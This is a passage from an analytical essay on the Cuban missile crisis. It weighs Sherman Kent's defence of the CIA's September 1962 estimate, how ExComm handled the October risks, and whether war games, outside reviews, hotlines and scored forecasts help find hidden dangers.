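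Sherman Kent ran the CIA office that drafted such estimates. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, an initially classified article, Kent (1964) admitted that his analysts had reached the wrong conclusion but argued that they had reasoned well. By 19 September, they had no evidence that Moscow had decided to send strategic missiles. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports from observers on the ground that pointed to the missiles. Kent thought that at most two or three of these should have "stopped the clock", and that none had been available in time. Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, supports Kent on the timing, since the CIA circulated the first credible report on 21 September.

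Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on the Soviet record, and Khrushchev's government had acted cautiously in earlier crises. Kent also rejected his critics' alternatives. He argued that an estimate that only listed everything the Soviets might do would be useless to a planner, and that if analysts always predicted the worst, officials would either stop listening or become alarmed and make a drastically wrong decision.

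### Signals and noise

The best support for Kent's defense is a 1965 essay by Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor. The CIA's *National Intelligence Estimates* (1967) reprints it to train analysts. She distinguished signals, the clues that point to what an opponent will really do, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading clues around them. After the event, people remember the signals and forget the noise. She compared them to readers who turn to the last page of a detective story and then find the clues easy to spot.

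Before the crisis, the CIA received 3,500 reports of missiles in Cuba, according to its director, John McCone. A presidential advisory board later counted 35 that referred to the real deployment, and McCone counted eight. Even by the board's count, 99 percent of the reports were wrong. Refugees had been reporting missiles for a year and a half, and those whose stories the agencies could check had usually seen anti-aircraft missiles or no missiles at all. False alarms had caused similar fatigue before Pearl Harbor, where the navy checked seven reports of Japanese submarines in the week before the attack and found all seven false.

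Analysts could also fit a real signal into the wrong theory. Some of the Soviet ships had unusually large hatches and rode high in the water, as a ship does when it carries bulky but light cargo such as missiles. The shipping experts knew that these ships had been built to carry lumber, and apparently supposed that Moscow could spare them more easily than others. Wohlstetter noted that this explanation fit the facts, but it was wrong.

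In August, McCone had predicted the missiles, reasoning that the Soviets would not install so many anti-aircraft missiles unless they had something important to protect. Fred Greene, who defended the agencies in another essay in the CIA's training volume, replied that Moscow had also sent such missiles to Indonesia and Iraq. Anyone who applied McCone's rule everywhere would have raised several false alarms. Treating him as the better analyst because he was right about Cuba would be outcome bias, though he deserves credit for noticing that the pattern of shipments had changed.

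McCone told ExComm on 31 October that the September estimate had not fully appraised the available reports, according to a memorandum in the CIA's *The Aftermath*. He had good reason to remind his colleagues of that. Still, Wohlstetter dates the first report from San Cristóbal, the area where the missiles were found, to 9 September, so Kent overstated his case slightly if he meant that no relevant report existed before the estimate. That report looked like many earlier ones and stands out only because later photographs confirmed it.

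### Where Kent's defense fails

The weakest part of the estimate did not depend on secret information. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007), an article in the CIA's own journal, points to the assumption, which nobody seems to have tested, that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. But Khrushchev expected that the United States would not dare to attack the missiles once they were ready to fire.

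Kent's analysts thought that Moscow wanted to deter an American invasion, but Kent conceded that they did not ask whether Moscow might see long-range missiles as a stronger deterrent. Considering that possibility would have given them a motive for the deployment they thought unlikely. Garthoff blames the failure to predict the deployment on a lack of "estimative empathy", meaning that American intelligence did not appreciate how much the missiles were meant to defend and deter.

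The Americans also expected a missile base to bring a conspicuous rise in Soviet personnel, and they were wrongly reassured when they did not see one. They believed that about 4,000 Soviet personnel were in Cuba. Zegart gives the real number as 41,900, which the Americans did not learn for 25 years.

Kent thought Khrushchev's retreat partly vindicated the analysts, because it showed that they had understood the American mood and Khrushchev had not. They had missed the deployment, he wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". But Kent was judging Khrushchev's decision by its result, and he almost certainly did not know that Kennedy had secretly promised to remove the missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev came away with that promise and a pledge not to invade Cuba, so his gamble was less clearly a mistake than it looked in 1964.

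It was reasonable to think the deployment unlikely. Smith mainly criticizes how the analysts presented that judgment, and that criticism is fair. Kent wrote as if the analysts had to choose between giving their best guess and raising false alarms, but they could have given their best guess, stated the assumption behind it, and said how likely they were to be wrong and what signs to look for if they were. American officials now expect estimates to cover improbable but very damaging outcomes.

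A less confident estimate might have led to an earlier discovery. No American plane photographed San Cristóbal between 5 September and 14 October. Clouds and storms caused some of the delay, and so did the fear of losing another U-2 after China shot one down on 9 September. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, written the day before the estimate, mentions that top officials realized they might not detect some developments once the Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were working. If the analysts had put the chance of strategic missiles in Cuba at even one in ten, advocates of more flights would have had a stronger case, though they might still have lost.

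The CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, a book review, denies that the gap in the flights was an intelligence failure. *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, in War on the Rocks, notes that the missiles had been on the island for five weeks when they were found and calls the episode closer to a near-failure. The second description is better. The review counts the discovery as a success because it came in time, but that was partly because the weather cleared when it did.

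### Was the conduct of October culpable?

Wohlstetter thought that leaders could act on uncertain warnings if they divided their response into small steps. Kennedy announced a quarantine, threatened to board ships and then had the navy board one, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter. Each step limited contact with Soviet forces. Small steps also protect against dangers that nobody has identified, because a leader who pauses after each one may discover a danger while he can still stop.

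By this standard Kennedy did better than most of his advisers. Zegart concludes from the ExComm tapes that Kennedy would have ordered an air strike if he had decided on the first day instead of the seventh. He also put off retaliating for the U-2 shot down over Cuba, and gave Khrushchev time and a way to retreat. Each of these choices also made Soviet troops less likely to use their tactical warheads, a danger he could only partly see.

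Meanwhile, Kennedy's government kept bringing American forces close to Soviet ones. Destroyers hunted the Soviet submarine B-59 until it surfaced, and a routine air-sampling flight strayed over the Soviet Union. The air force test-launched a long-range missile from California, which Bernstein thinks Soviet agents might have mistaken for the start of an attack. On 16 October, the first day of the crisis, the Kennedy brothers wanted new sabotage raids on Cuba. According to Bernstein, they apparently did not realize that the Cubans and Soviets might mistake a raid for the start of an invasion.

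Bernstein blames the leaders for neglecting dangers they could have recognized. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, wrote to Kennedy on 18 October, advising him to try diplomacy first because he could turn to other measures if it failed. ExComm rejected a secret approach after little debate. As far as the records show, no one asked what right an American president had to risk the lives of people in other countries.

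More caution would sometimes have required giving up very little. The flight to collect air samples could have waited a week. Suppose a planner had put the chance that it would lead to all-out war at only one in 100,000. The Joint Chiefs expected an American first strike to kill 600 million people, so the expected toll would have been 6,000 deaths, far too many to risk for routine data on Soviet nuclear tests. The planner could have seen this without imagining the northern lights or a lost pilot, just by asking which operations near the Soviet border were unnecessary. McNamara suspended such flights after the plane went astray, so he could have suspended them earlier.

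The submarines illustrate a second kind of neglect. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted by SKMurphy, Schelling wrote that surprise includes both what occurs to no one and what "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of". Nobody in Washington seems to have asked the Soviets to confirm that their submarine crews had received the surfacing procedure.

One argument against blaming the leaders is that caution was also dangerous, sometimes in ways they could not see. While ExComm deliberated, Soviet crews were finishing the missile sites, and by 28 October all the medium-range missiles were ready to fire. Soviet troops were also unloading tactical warheads that the Americans knew nothing about. Secret talks might have given Khrushchev the weeks he needed to complete the base and announce it. On the ExComm tape of 24 October, Kennedy worries about the submarines, and McNamara replies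 that leaving them alone would be extremely dangerous because the navy could easily lose a ship. Practice charges were meant as a gentler alternative to sinking the submarines.

A president also cannot check every flight and patrol himself. ExComm had already taken over decisions that normally belonged to junior commanders, and its members were typing their own papers to protect the secret. Wohlstetter warned that this worked for a couple of weeks but meant neglecting everything else, including a war between India and China. If a few exhausted men had taken on still more decisions, they would have made mistakes of their own.

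These are good answers to some of the charges. Delay and haste both carried unknown risks, so Kennedy's choice of a quarantine over secret talks was defensible, and so was the navy's effort to find the submarines. Harassing them until they surfaced is harder to defend, because destroyers could have followed them without dropping explosives, though they might have lost track of some. Officials had no such excuse for the routine flight and the missile test, since canceling them would have created no comparable danger. They were at fault for not reviewing such operations, but not for failing to foresee what went wrong in each one.

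Soviet leaders have less excuse than Kennedy for the danger at sea. Unlike him, they could have seen it, because they knew about the nuclear torpedoes and had received the surfacing procedure.

### War games and outside reviews

Schelling's remark that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him applies most to someone planning alone. A war game at least adds an opponent, who may think of moves the planner would not. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American Pacific fleet in the Second World War, later wrote that officers at the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so often that nothing surprised them except the suicide attacks by Japanese pilots. This is the most famous testimony in favor of war games, but Nimitz wrote it after the war, and Pearl Harbor had certainly surprised the navy. His exception also supports Schelling, because the players missed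 a tactic that seemed unthinkable to them.

Teams that imitate an enemy may produce only a caricature. Kent described an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff and recruited former communists to make it realistic. They soon gave "impeccable Marxist solutions" to Soviet problems, which Kent thought neither Stalin nor Khrushchev would have considered. He concluded that such teams did not necessarily do better than ordinary experts.

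War games are probably most useful for finding dangers that arise when two sides' secrets combine. If an umpire had privately given one team nuclear torpedoes and a broken radio, the other team might have learned what practice depth charges could provoke, though someone would first have had to think of including the torpedoes. Nobody has compared the routes that games predicted with those that later opened in real crises, so the evidence that games help comes mostly from the experience of people who played them.

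The evidence for outside reviews is stronger, though the best of it comes from other fields. Bennett reports that airlines and anesthetists greatly reduced their accidents by studying near misses as well as disasters. Governments have far fewer nuclear incidents to study and strong reasons to hide them. An adversary may also be creating the danger deliberately, which is rare in aviation and anesthesia.

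Reviewers have found nuclear dangers that the responsible officials had tolerated. Late in 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe with a weapons scientist and saw how few American guards stood between allied crews and American nuclear bombs. Their report helped persuade Kennedy to order locks for such weapons in June 1962. A lock blocks many routes to nuclear war, including ones nobody has imagined, because it stops unauthorized users whatever their reasons. Inspectors can test whether a lock works, though no one can show that one has ever prevented a nuclear explosion.

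A reviewer's independence also makes a difference. After the missile crisis, the intelligence agencies reviewed their own work at the request of the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board and were mostly pleased with it. One board member called McCone's praise for the CIA a "snow job". In February 1963 the board gave the agencies poor marks for their work before 14 October and high marks for their work afterward. Self-interest had probably made the agencies too kind to themselves, but hindsight may also have made the board too harsh, since it knew by then where the missiles had been.

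### Direct lines and written predictions

A direct line between capitals can help leaders explain an incident before the other side acts on it, but it cannot reveal a danger that neither government knows about. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American planes taking off in the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship. His message is good evidence that such a line can prevent a misunderstanding, though nobody knows what the Soviets would have done without it.

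A government also has to use its hotline. The Indian and Pakistani armies had one in March 2022, when India fired a missile by accident, yet Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once. In May 2025, the two countries' ceasefire followed a call on the same line. A hotline would have done little good on the submarine B-59, because Moscow could barely reach the boat. It might have helped more after the U-2 shootdown, if Khrushchev had known that a Soviet general was responsible and had been willing to admit it.

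A forecast written down before the outcome, like the September estimate, can be checked afterward. The estimate's conclusions contain no probabilities, however, so nobody can say how wrong the analysts were. The outcome would be strong evidence of overconfidence if they privately put the chance of a missile deployment at one in a thousand, but much weaker evidence if they put it at one in five.

Kent's office produced between 50 and 80 estimates a year. If each had included one numbered forecast of something unlikely, two years would have yielded at least 100 of them, and a reviewer could have checked whether events to which the analysts gave a 10 percent chance happened about one time in ten. This would have worked for many of the smaller events that lead toward nuclear war, such as a shipment of arms or a shot at an aircraft, though not for nuclear war itself, which is too rare to score.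 Forecasters could also record how much probability they had set aside for causes they had not listed, and later count how often such a cause turned out to be responsible. Neither ExComm nor the mechanics who left too little room for "all other problems" in a car had such a record to learn from.
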